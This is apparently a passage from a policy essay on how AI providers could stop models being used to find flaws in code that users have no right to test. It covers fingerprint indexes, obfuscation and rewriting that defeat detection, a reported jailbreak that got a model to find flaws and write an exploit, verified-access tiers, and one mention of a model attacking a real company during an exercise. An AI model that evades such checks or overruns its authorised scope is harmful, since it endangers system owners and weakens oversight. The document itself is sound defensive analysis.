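An agent's session usually also contains easier clues, such as folder names, licence notices and the repository's address. An honest user has no reason to remove them, so the provider could recognise the code in many cases without fingerprints. But an agent can find a flaw without the code reaching the provider. It might run a testing program on the user's computer and send the model only the crash report.

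It would make sense to run a classifier first and check fingerprints only when someone seems to be looking for vulnerabilities. People often ask for help with public code, and most want a new feature or an explanation. If the classifier in the invented example narrowed the million requests to 50,000 and kept all 2,000 improper ones, the same fingerprint check would produce 480 false alarms instead of 9,980, and its precision would be 80%. The real precision would probably be lower, because people who ask for security checks are especially likely to send libraries.

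### Who would keep the index

A provider could afford to store the fingerprints. In their test on web pages, Schleimer and colleagues kept 2% of the hashes, using settings that catch any shared run of 149 characters, about the length that GitHub compares. At that rate, ten terabytes of code would produce about 200 billion fingerprints. They would take up 1.6 terabytes at eight bytes each, plus space to record where each one came from.

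For public code, an outside body could keep one index for all providers. Software Heritage, an archive of public source code, gives each file a permanent identifier that leads back to its repository and authors, and Gurioli and colleagues suggest using these identifiers to label matches. GitHub is another candidate, since it already offers its matching service to other AI tools. AboutCode's *AI-Generated Code Search*, an open-source project with EU funding, says existing indexes are either closed and expensive or too big to share. It plans to keep its own index smaller by adding a fragment only if the index doesn't already contain a close match.

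Any index will be slightly out of date. GitHub refreshes its index every few months, so the newest code may be missing. This gap matters less for an established project, because most lines in a new version are old, but a new project would have no protection until the next refresh.

To keep its code secret, a bank could compute the fingerprints itself and send the provider only those, but they would still reveal something about the code. Anyone who obtained the index could guess a piece of the code, hash it and check whether the hash was in the index. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel mention that researchers have used neural networks to partly reconstruct images from their PhotoDNA fingerprints.

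The provider would also have to check who is registering code. Someone who registered a competitor's program, or PHP, could stop other people from testing it. Registration therefore needs the same proof of control as a request to test, such as a key that a maintainer places in the official repository. *Perceptual hashing technology*, from the British regulator Ofcom, makes a related point about databases of image fingerprints. Users have to trust that the contents are right, and outsiders may find them difficult to examine. If the provider refused a developer's request, the developer would need to know which registered project matched and have some way to dispute the match.

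### Could the model recognise the code itself?

A model trained on most of the public code on the internet may recognise PHP's source, so the provider might not need an index. This would work best for famous projects. Schneier and Lie note that models perform best on material that resembles their training data, such as widely used open-source software. A small library, a project newer than the model's training data or a bank's private code would be much harder to recognise.

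Models are also unreliable about where code comes from. Gurioli and colleagues cite a study of chatbots that link to sources for the code they write. Up to 48% of Gemini's links were unrelated to the code. They call it precarious to rely on a model's memory, because researchers still don't understand well what models retain or why. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (2025) examines methods for detecting whether a particular piece of code was in a model's training data, including code with changed names or edited statements. Even a perfect method would show only that the model had seen the code before, and much of the code a model has seen is trivial, such as solutions to the FizzBuzz exercise.

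Misleading names could affect a model's judgement too. Jones and colleagues found that models almost stopped recognising real websites when the address was local, and a folder called "my-homework" might similarly make a model less likely to recognise PHP's source code. The model's impression is still useful because it takes almost no effort to obtain and could prompt a search of the index when the user has edited the code too heavily for an automatic match. But the provider should refuse a request only if that search finds matching code, so that it can show the user which lines matched and in which project.

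## How well would code recognition work against someone hiding the code?

An attacker who expects a provider to screen for PHP's source code can alter the code before submitting it. The changes have to leave the flaw in place, because a flaw that exists only in the altered copy is useless against a real website. Making code hard to read without changing what it does is called obfuscation.

Most of the evidence on recognising altered code comes from research on plagiarism, software licences and duplicated code. The researchers compared known pairs of programs. They did not test a provider's check, which would have to search a huge index and would deal mostly with innocent users. In principle, each disguise defeats some fingerprints and leaves others usable:

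| Disguise | What should still match | What should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Changed names and layout | Winnowing on normalised tokens, syntax trees | A hash of the whole file |
| Restructured code | Winnowing on any untouched stretches, embeddings to some extent | Winnowing on the rewritten stretches |
| Translation into another programming language | A comparison of what the programs do | Winnowing, syntax trees |
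| Compiled form | Fingerprints of the compiled instructions | Anything computed from source code |
| Small excerpts | Winnowing, from about six lines upwards | Comparisons of whole files |

### Renaming and restructuring

Renaming identifiers is easy but does little to hide code, because normalising the code removes the names. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) notes that leading plagiarism detectors are somewhat resistant to changes in wording, but not to every automated method of disguising code.

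Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, asked five coding agents to rewrite a face-swapping program line by line, changing the names but keeping the same files. They compared the results with the original using JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores names and measures how much of the code consists of shared runs of tokens. The median similarity was 64%, or 51% when the agents also had to change the style of programming within each file. Unrelated projects in the same study never scored above 10.5%, so a provider could have recognised most of these versions. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose two versions scored 16% and 8%.

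Restructured code is harder to recognise. In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) wrote 51 small rules for rewriting code without changing its behaviour, such as turning one kind of loop into another. They tested 14 detectors on pairs of programs from three standard collections, after applying all the rules to one program in each pair. Where they could run the original and altered programs on the same inputs, they found no differences in behaviour.

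They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of true matches a detector finds with the share of its reported matches that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100. The table gives results for six detectors on two of the collections.

| Detector | How it works | Java contest programs, before and after | C exercises, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Trained on tokens | 94.1 → 19.9 | 99.7 → 52.9 |
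| xASTNN | Trained on syntax trees | 92.9 → 15.7 | 99.3 → 90.4 |
| FA-AST | Trained on trees with added links | 99.0 → 43.5 | 94.6 → 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | General language model | 98.5 → 57.6 | 96.5 → 82.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | General language model | 99.2 → 73.2 | 93.9 → 91.9 |
| Jev | Model that returns a decision score | 99.8 → 91.4 | 93.6 → 92.5 |

A high score on unaltered code was a poor guide to how well a detector worked on disguised code. Specially trained detectors had 25 results above 90 on unaltered code, and 21 of these fell by at least ten points when the code was disguised. The kind of edit mattered more than the number of edits. Reordering the code made almost no difference, but replacing parts of it or adding parts that do nothing often did.

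Most failures were missed matches, but two tree-based detectors made the opposite error. On a collection of single Java methods, they wrongly matched about 98.6% of unrelated pairs once the code had changed, so a provider using either detector would have stopped nearly everyone.

These results don't directly measure how well a provider would do. In both collections in the table, two programs count as a match if they solve the same problem, even if different people wrote them independently. A provider would only need to recognise altered copies of files it already holds, which is easier, so it would probably miss fewer matches. But many of the matches that Xu and colleagues count as correct would be false alarms for a provider, because neither program derives from the other.

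### Rewriting a whole project

In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects the encoding of text files, released a version that a coding agent had rewritten from scratch. The new version had a more permissive licence, and the original author objected that the old licence still applied. The maintainer replied that JPlag had found at most 1.29% similarity between the versions.

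To test how much such a score proves, Moumoula and colleagues gave three agents the source code of six Python projects and asked them to rewrite each one with a new architecture, repeating each combination three times. The 54 rewrites had a median similarity of 12.6% to the originals. A provider that flagged everything above 10.5%, the highest score between unrelated projects, would have recognised 32 of them. With a threshold of 25%, it would have recognised 12. A real provider would probably need a threshold well above 10.5%, because it would compare each request with far more than six projects and some unrelated code would score higher by chance.

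The same agent could produce very different results from the same instructions. Three attempts by Claude Haiku 4.5 at one project scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. For every combination of agent and project, at least one attempt in three scored below 25%. The median rewriting session took half an hour, followed by 20 minutes of repairs. But all six projects had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and PHP is much larger.

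Checking each function separately might work better than these project-wide scores suggest, because agents sometimes left original files in place. One rewrite scored 80.4% in a project where this happened. But an attacker interested in a single function would have less code to disguise.

The researchers also looked for traces that might survive a complete rewrite, such as the outside libraries a program uses and its distinctive constants. The rewrites kept 48% of these traces on average, compared with 13% in unrelated projects. But one of the researchers had written a separate program for each of the six tasks without copying the original, and on a similar measure these programs shared slightly more with the originals than the rewrites did. Any face-swapping program, for example, needs much the same libraries. A provider that relied on such traces would often mistake a competitor's own product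 for a disguised copy. The comparison is rough, because the researcher wrote only one such program for each task and had read the originals.

### Translated code, compiled programs and excerpts

Translating code into another programming language changes both its tokens and its grammar, so winnowing and syntax trees have little to compare. AI models can already translate short pieces of code reliably. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had models translate small functions from four languages into Python and tested the results. GPT-4.1 succeeded 92.9% of the time. The researchers didn't measure whether a detector could link the translation to its source.

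Some flaws disappear when code is translated into another programming language. A C program may write past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of text, which can let an attacker take control. Python manages memory automatically, so ordinary Python code normally can't contain this mistake. The database flaw in the invented login page would remain, because a programmer can make that mistake in almost any language.

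Source fingerprints don't work on a compiled program, which consists of instructions for a machine. In *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks*, Fedorov, Monden and colleagues (2026) fingerprinted the instructions instead. They had three AI models paraphrase 352 Java files, compiled the results and compared short sequences of instructions with those from the originals. Sequences of two or three instructions worked best. Longer ones were more likely to stop matching when a model changed the structure of the code.

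Their score combines the share of paraphrased copies that the method recognised with the share of unrelated files that it correctly cleared. With the weakest settings left out, it averaged 0.86 for files paraphrased by ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and 0.93 for files paraphrased by each of the other two models. Those scores are good for comparing two files, but much less good for searching through many. If a score of 0.93 meant 93% on both measures, 7% of comparisons with unrelated files would produce a false match. Assuming the errors were independent, an unrelated file compared with 100 registered files would almost certainly match at least one.

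The real figures could also be worse, since Fedorov and colleagues chose their thresholds using the same files they tested on. Java is a favourable case because its compiled instructions stay fairly close to the source. A C compiler produces different instructions for different processors and settings, so a provider would have to index many compiled versions of each project.

A provider can't ignore compiled programs, because models can analyse them without source code. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* describes a benchmark in which agents search compiled programs of about 40 megabytes for planted backdoors. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 49% of these tasks. An index of source code alone would miss this kind of work. A company that registered its code could also register its compiled releases to close part of this gap.

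An attacker does not need to alter small excerpts to hide their source. Gurioli and colleagues found that one or two lines are usually too few to identify where code came from. Fedorov and colleagues left out files of 30 lines or fewer, so they did not test whether instruction fingerprints would work on an excerpt that short. An attacker could submit a few lines at a time, but the model would then have to judge each piece without seeing the rest.

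### What disguise costs the attacker

Changes that stop a fingerprint from matching code may also stop the model from finding the code's flaws. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, using 15 models and 565 flawed files in four programming languages. They counted a detection as successful only if the model named the right type of flaw.

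Disguising the code changed the overall success rate surprisingly little. Models missed some flaws they had found in the plain code but found others they had missed. DeepSeek-V3 identified 24% of the flaws in the Python files as written, 28% after the researchers replaced the names with meaningless ones, and 29% after they removed the comments. Li and colleagues suggest that names and comments sometimes mislead a model about what the code does.

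The heaviest disguise, which replaces a program's logic with coded instructions and adds a small interpreter to run them, lowered success rates much more. DeepSeek-R1's success rate on C++ files fell from 24% to 5%. GPT-4o wrote the disguised versions, and any flaws it accidentally removed would also have lowered the scores. Coding agents built on GPT-5 models did better than the plain models, but heavy disguise affected them too.

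All these models are old, and a stronger model may lose less performance on obfuscated code. In tests by Wen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 translated obfuscated functions correctly 90.0% of the time, nearly as often as plain ones, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-14B fell from 71.8% to 59.6%. Asking a model to make the code readable first usually didn't help. Translation is a different task from finding flaws, and most of the obfuscation was light, but the results suggest that meaningless names will not protect a program from a capable model.

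Rewriting the code from scratch may also remove the flaw. Moumoula and colleagues checked each rewrite with five or six test cases that ran 20% to 58% of the original's lines. Eight of the 54 rewrites failed even these tests. Security flaws tend to involve unusual input that ordinary tests don't cover, so a rewrite could pass every test without keeping the flaw. It could also contain new flaws that would be useless against the original.

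Small excerpts also produce false findings because they can leave out checks made elsewhere in the code. For example, a function may copy a visitor's text without checking its length because another function has already checked it. A model that sees only the copying function may report a serious flaw where none exists.

False findings are mostly a nuisance to someone attacking public software, who can test each one on their own copy of the original. They are a bigger problem for a thief who has only a fragment of a bank's private code and can test findings only on the bank's own systems, where someone may notice.

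An attacker therefore risks least by making changes that preserve behaviour exactly. Normalised fingerprints should catch the lightest of these, such as renaming. The rules that Xu and colleagues applied also preserved behaviour, as far as tests could show, yet they defeated many detectors. A fingerprint check would probably be weakest against this kind of restructuring. Winnowing on whole functions would be most useful to test against it too, since none of the 14 detectors worked that way.

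### Matching structure and behaviour

A provider could respond by comparing features that don't change when code is restructured. *Same Same But Different* (2025) presents Nocte, a plagiarism detector designed to do this. On four collections of real programs, Nocte performed better than other methods when someone had reorganised the code or inserted extra statements, and about as well in other cases.

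To compare behaviour, the provider would run the user's program and a protected program on the same inputs and check whether the results match. This should still work after code has been translated into another programming language or compiled, but it needs complete programs that run. Xu and colleagues had 758 complete contest programs, but could compile only 557 and got usable test runs from 383. Their collection of single Java methods couldn't run at all, and much of the code people paste into a chat would have the same problem.

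Behaviour is also a poor guide to where code came from. Two web servers written by rival companies should respond to many requests in the same way, because both follow the same published standards. Matching on behaviour would therefore produce more false alarms than matching on text. It would also somewhat reduce users' privacy, since the provider would have to assemble and run a customer's whole program when the customer had asked about only part of it.

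A language model could compare the code without running it. On the altered contest programs, 98% of the matches Jev reported were correct by the collection's own standard. But that standard counts two independent solutions to the same problem as a match, so a provider would have to ask the model the narrower question of whether the code was copied, and test it again.

### Watching whole sessions

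If a user submits one function at a time, a provider can add up the matches across a session. The provider may also see the original code before it is disguised, because a user who asks a hosted model to rewrite a project has to send it the project first. In the study by Moumoula and colleagues, only the session record showed that an agent had worked from the original. The request itself would not arouse suspicion, because programmers often ask for code to be restructured. An attacker can avoid leaving a session record with the provider by rewriting the code with an open-weight model.

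False alarms also add up. If an ordinary request has a 0.1% chance of wrongly matching a protected project, the chance of at least one wrong match in a session of 500 requests is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. The provider would need several matches with the same project before acting, and more in longer sessions.

The loss of privacy depends on how long the provider keeps records. Counting matches within a session needs only a temporary tally, but linking sessions over months, or linking accounts that seem to belong to the same person, requires a history of what each customer has worked on. Storing fingerprints instead of code would reduce this loss but not eliminate it, because fingerprints also reveal something about the code. Customers whose contracts forbid the provider to keep their data would need an exemption, which attackers would have a reason to seek.

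### Recording matches without announcing them

An attacker who is refused immediately knows that the disguise failed, and can keep changing the code until a request goes through. Scores varied widely across repeated rewrites, so this might not take many attempts. If the provider instead answers as usual and quietly records the match, the attacker learns nothing about the threshold. For public code, attackers can still test a disguise with their own plagiarism detector, but its score may differ from the provider's.

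However, recording silently also gives the attacker the answer. The record may help the provider close an account or warn a maintainer later, but by then the attacker may have used the flaw. Silent recording makes more sense for general review requests than for requests for a working exploit, which the provider should withhold until it has proof of permission.

Keeping matches secret would harm honest users too. In the invented example of a million requests, 84% of the flags were false alarms, so most of the people on the provider's list would be innocent. A developer who doesn't know about a match can't dispute it. The list would also be sensitive because it would show who had looked for flaws in which software, and a thief or a government might want to see it. The provider could reduce these risks by deleting unconfirmed matches after a few weeks and having a person review a record before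 it affects anyone's account.

### Treating disguise as a warning sign

Heavily obfuscated code is often easy to spot, even when its origin is hard to identify. Its names may be meaningless, and it may be several times longer than its task requires. A provider could treat obfuscation as a reason for caution, but developers have many honest reasons to obfuscate code. Wen and colleagues point out that companies do it to protect their intellectual property, and that their own staff may later have to maintain or audit the obfuscated code. Websites routinely send browsers compressed JavaScript with one-letter names so that pages load faster.

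Companies also use AI to test their own obfuscation. Quarkslab's *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to* describes a customer who had a model reverse engineer one of the customer's own obfuscated libraries. The model recovered the hidden text strings, and the customer concluded that obfuscation no longer worked. Quarkslab thought this conclusion was wrong, but not entirely. A provider that refused to analyse obfuscated code would have prevented this test.

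Suppose, as an invented example, that a provider receives 50,000 requests to find flaws in code, and 2,000 of them are improper. Half of the improper requests contain disguised code, and so do 5% of the others. Disguised code would then appear in 1,000 improper requests and 2,400 proper ones. About 29% of the requests with disguised code would be improper, compared with 4% of all requests. Disguise would be a useful clue, but if the provider refused requests on that basis alone, about seven in ten refusals would be wrong.

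The sign would also be absent from some of the most effective disguises, because a project that an agent has rewritten with a new architecture can look like ordinary, readable code.

The provider could more reasonably ask for proof of permission when it sees obfuscated code. The company with the obfuscated library could probably supply it, but it would have to tell the provider which secret product it was testing. An analyst studying a virus found on a hospital's computers could not, because the only person able to give permission is the criminal who wrote it. The provider would instead have to check who the analyst is and whom they work for.

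## What do AI providers check today?

Anthropic and OpenAI already check an analyst's identity and employer, but only for customers who want more help with security work than the public gets. For everyone else, classifiers block requests based on the type of work, not the sender. Verified-access programmes loosen some of these blocks for people and organisations that have shown who they are and what they do.

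### Blocking by type of request

Anthropic has published the categories of work that its classifiers try to tell apart for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026.

| Class | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, evading antivirus software, extracting stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
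| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, repairing known flaws, studying logs, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow, though some blocks will happen by mistake |

Anthropic accepts that penetration tests are routine work for security professionals. In its view, a legitimate test differs from a harmful one in who runs it and with what authorisation. A classifier that has only the request has no good evidence of either, so Fable 5 should refuse requests for both kinds of test.

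The request about the invented login page probably belongs in the third class, since many models can find that flaw. Fable 5 may still refuse it, because Anthropic sets the classifiers to block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, knowing that this will stop some harmless work. Anthropic calls this buffer the safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The margin may be why Fable 5 refused to look for bugs in O'Toole's own database.

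The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A weak jailbreak may unblock only requests inside the margin, most of which are harmless. An attacker needs a stronger jailbreak to get the model to write exploits.

The block on what Anthropic calls "high-uplift vulnerability finding", which means finding flaws that other models can't, is difficult to apply. Uplift is what a tool lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. Nobody knows how hard the flaws in a file are to find until the model has looked, so a classifier would have to judge the model's answer or guess from the code.

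The line between allowed and blocked requests also shifts as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in December 2021. A model that found it then, when nothing else could, would have helped an attacker enormously. Every scanner detects it today, so a model that finds it now gives an attacker no advantage. By this reasoning, Fable 5's restrictions should loosen each time another company releases a better model.

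Meanwhile, the block stops defenders from finding flaws that they can't find any other way. If only Fable 5 can spot a mistake in PHP, PHP's maintainers need Fable 5 or a stronger model. Anthropic addresses this by giving such defenders a less restricted model through its access programme.

### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 became available, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic had released to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality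 in real time. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, also attributed the shutdown to the bar on foreign nationals.

The government's letter gave no details, so this explanation of the order relies on Anthropic's account. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

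Blocking that by type of request is hard. Programmers constantly ask models to fix code, but a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and the fix shows where the flaw was.

Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it was right to make the comparison, because a jailbreak matters little if it produces only what attackers can get elsewhere.

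Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes each blocked request to Opus 4.8, which found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. The change may therefore have inconvenienced honest programmers while people using Amazon's technique can still get much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards stop them.

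During the dispute, companies and officials had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4.

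Google also sells access to Claude through its cloud. Customers on its Agent Platform who want looser cyber safeguards must turn on data sharing with Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Neither role shows how Google checks people who use its own Gemini models for security work.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's programme used to have a single level. Anthropic told a successful applicant in an email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (September 2, 2026), that it would no longer block basic penetration testing, bug-bounty work or red teaming by default. Red teaming means imitating a real attacker to test an organisation's defences.

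On October 6 Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers. All of them now include its Mythos 5.2 model.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration tests, red teaming, writing exploits | Attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
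| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Evidence | Identity or business details, and a description of the work | Also a record of security testing | Also authorisation to test such systems, and a review that involves the US government |
| Account security | A second proof of identity at login, and API keys that expire within seven days | Logins that resist phishing, company devices, controls on outgoing network traffic, background checks | Also a single company login system, and malware protection on managed devices |
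| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals show a passport or another government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number.

A testing firm that wants Red Team Access also needs outside evidence of its competence. This can be an accreditation, full membership of an international association of incident-response teams, or a recent credit for a vulnerability in the public catalogue. A firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

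One recent credit could meet that standard, while a firm without a credit has to produce several documents. Anthropic doesn't promise to approve everyone who meets the standard.

Customers attest that they have the required account security, and Anthropic's software enforces only some of the requirements. For example, a customer's workspace stays inactive until its API-key settings comply. If a firm exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes some users.

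The analyst studying a virus on a hospital's computers would fit Defense Access. They might need it even though Anthropic classes taking malware apart as benign, because an older October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis for ordinary users.

The programme suits the consultant from the login example less well. Individuals can't apply for Red Team Access, so a consultant who works alone would need a registered business. Without an accreditation or a credit, they would also need a second certified tester. To test for clients, they would need another approval, as a managed service. Clients may receive finished reports but may not prompt the model or read its raw output.

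### OpenAI's Blue and Red

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for work such as confirming vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking patches, and Daybreak Red is for advanced security tests and vulnerability research.

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation fills in a form and completes a business check through the verification company Persona, and OpenAI then decides whether it is suitable. Red customers must also have their staff log in through their own company's login system. For GPT-6 Cyber, the most restricted model, OpenAI by default accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses. Approval doesn't loosen any restrictions until an administrator turns Daybreak on for particular staff or projects.

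In August, OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as chaining exploits, bypassing a login check or gaining extra rights on a machine.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

Blue access would unblock about five out of 1,000 such requests. Blue removes the outer safeguards that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI has also trained the model to refuse the riskiest work. Red customers get a different model, which OpenAI trained to refuse much less. The test covered only advanced requests, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with everyday defence. It also measured the models' willingness to answer more than the quality of their answers.

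One of OpenAI's published examples is a request for a program that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the cookies stored by the Chrome browser. Cookies keep people logged in to websites, so a thief could use such a program to get into a victim's accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused with or without Blue. Nothing in the published request shows whose computer it is or whether the owner has agreed. For GPT-5.6-Cyber, the main check is whether OpenAI has approved the account.

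OpenAI has since become stricter with individuals. In August it offered both tiers to approved individuals and organisations, but individuals can now apply only for Blue, with a few exceptions. Blue still loosens the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced that model on November 5, and even Red customers need separate approval to use it.

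Anthropic has made nearly the opposite choice. Individuals who pass its checks can use Mythos 5.2, but only for a limited range of work.

### The ideas behind the programmes

Both programmes resemble what policy researchers call differential access: arranging access to AI so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. The first argument for this is that attackers may steal a strong model, build one or wait for an open-weight one. If a provider has refused all security work in the meantime, defenders will face those attackers with weaker tools.

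Under a 2025 version of the idea, developers grade a model's skill in each kind of security work from 0 (none) to 6 (that of a well-resourced state). The model's highest grade guides how freely they share it. They promote weak models to as many defenders as possible and manage access to stronger ones, with stricter checks for riskier abilities. They deny access to the most dangerous models by default, except to a few defenders who can keep the model secure and whom many other people depend on.

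Anthropic has moved along this scale. It first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, which was close to denial by default, and now manages access through tiers. The 2025 proposal was more generous to individuals, as its scheme could have given working exploits to tens of thousands of vetted independent researchers. Anthropic reserves exploit-writing for organisations, as OpenAI does with its advanced tier.

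For the most dangerous models, the proposal suggested the developer could run the tests and hand over only the results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for its code scanner, Claude Security. Customers have been able to run scans with Mythos 5 since August 21. They receive findings and suggested patches, but can't steer the model towards writing an exploit. This reduces the harm a dishonest customer can do, but someone who managed to scan stolen code would still get a list of its flaws.

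Wybitul proposes checking credentials for each answer instead of relaxing restrictions for a whole account. The provider would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide which credential each category requires. As the model wrote an answer, a classifier would identify its category, and the system would check whether the user had the matching credential. If not, the system could refuse and tell the user which credential was missing. If the classification was uncertain, the system could answer but keep a more detailed record.

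Wybitul points out that asking for credentials needn't make anyone worse off if the provider asks only where it would otherwise refuse. Users could verify themselves or accept the refusal they would have received anyway. The choice is harder for questions that models now answer freely, because honest users would have to verify themselves too.

The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments, and most of its examples come from biology. Wybitul also considered giving different models to users with different credentials, but thought this impractical because a provider might have to maintain dozens of models. OpenAI's cyber models apply that approach on a small scale, in one field.

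Credentials seem to suit biology better than security. A certificate for handling dangerous pathogens is fairly good evidence that a person is allowed to work with them. A penetration-testing certificate shows skill, but its holder is allowed to attack only systems whose owners have agreed, and those systems change with every contract. Under Wybitul's scheme, a provider would need to see a new credential for each job.

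### Who checks the target?

The requirements that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their tiers do not include a technical test of whether a user controls the target. To establish permission, both companies rely largely on what customers declare and agree to.

Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Its requirements for testing firms don't include that confirmation, although these firms mostly attack other people's systems. A client reference shows that one client hired the firm in the past year, but not that the firm has permission to test its next target. Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are allowed to test the type of system involved. This is the strongest of the three requirements, but Anthropic doesn't say that it checks each target afterwards.

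OpenAI's terms restrict Daybreak to systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test, and OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* tells users to define the permitted systems and actions themselves. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training should help prevent accidents like the one in which Claude attacked a real company during an exercise, but a dishonest user can write a false scope.

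OpenAI's arrangement with security companies comes closer to a check on each target. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) says that safeguards can include defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight, depending on the work. The security company agrees the limits with its client and keeps control of the model. A large testing firm has good reasons to be careful, since it could lose clients and face a lawsuit if it tested the wrong systems. But OpenAI would be relying on the firm to know who owns the systems it tests.

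Some of the account checks restrict network traffic without checking which systems the user targets. OpenAI's list of approved internet addresses limits where requests to GPT-6 Cyber come from, not which systems the user attacks. Anthropic requires Red Team members to control outgoing network traffic. A firm could use those controls to block traffic to everything except its clients' systems, but Anthropic's published list doesn't tell firms to do so.

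The companies could adapt existing checks to test whether a customer controls the system to be tested. A customer who buys Claude through Amazon Web Services (AWS) must create a special role in their AWS account before applying to Anthropic's programme, which proves that they administer the account. The same step could prove that they control servers hosted there. AWS already does something similar for its own testing agent. If a customer's domain is registered in the same AWS account, one click creates the DNS record and completes the verification.

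A contract has advantages over a technical test. It covers an infusion pump or a factory controller as easily as a website, and a verified company risks its reputation and its business if it breaks the terms. But a contract mostly works after the damage is done, once somebody has traced the attack.

### Stolen and resold accounts

An approved account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. From September 1, 2026, OpenAI required individual Daybreak users to use hardware security keys, small devices that confirm a login only on the genuine website. A thief who tricks a user into typing their password on a fake page can't open the account with the password alone.

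A hardware key doesn't protect API keys, because software can use API keys without anyone logging in. The activist in Anthropic's earlier case used stolen API keys for a month. Anthropic now requires API keys in its Defense Access tier to expire within seven days, so anyone repeating this there would have to steal new ones several times. From December 15, the tier will stop accepting API keys.

Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes a replacement for permanent keys, which can leak. A customer's software proves its identity through a system the customer already uses, such as a cloud account, and receives a credential that soon expires. An intruder who controls the customer's cloud account could still request new credentials.

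These checks don't stop an account holder from giving others access. Someone selling access can hand over the hardware key, or type in a buyer's questions and pass on the answers. The passport and selfie identify the applicant, but the provider can't use them to tell who is asking a question six months later.

Both companies forbid resale, and Anthropic can remove a firm that serves customers without approval. In Anthropic's two higher tiers, firms may add only members of the team named in the application, which limits how many outsiders a corrupt firm could admit openly. Otherwise, the companies rely on noticing unusual activity, which a seller who relays a few questions a day may not produce.

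### Dishonest employees

An employee with approved access can misuse it without stealing or buying an account. Anthropic mainly addresses this risk by requiring Red Team applicants to attest to background checks and company-controlled devices. Both companies also let administrators limit access to particular staff. Background checks can reveal past misconduct, but many dishonest employees have no record of any.

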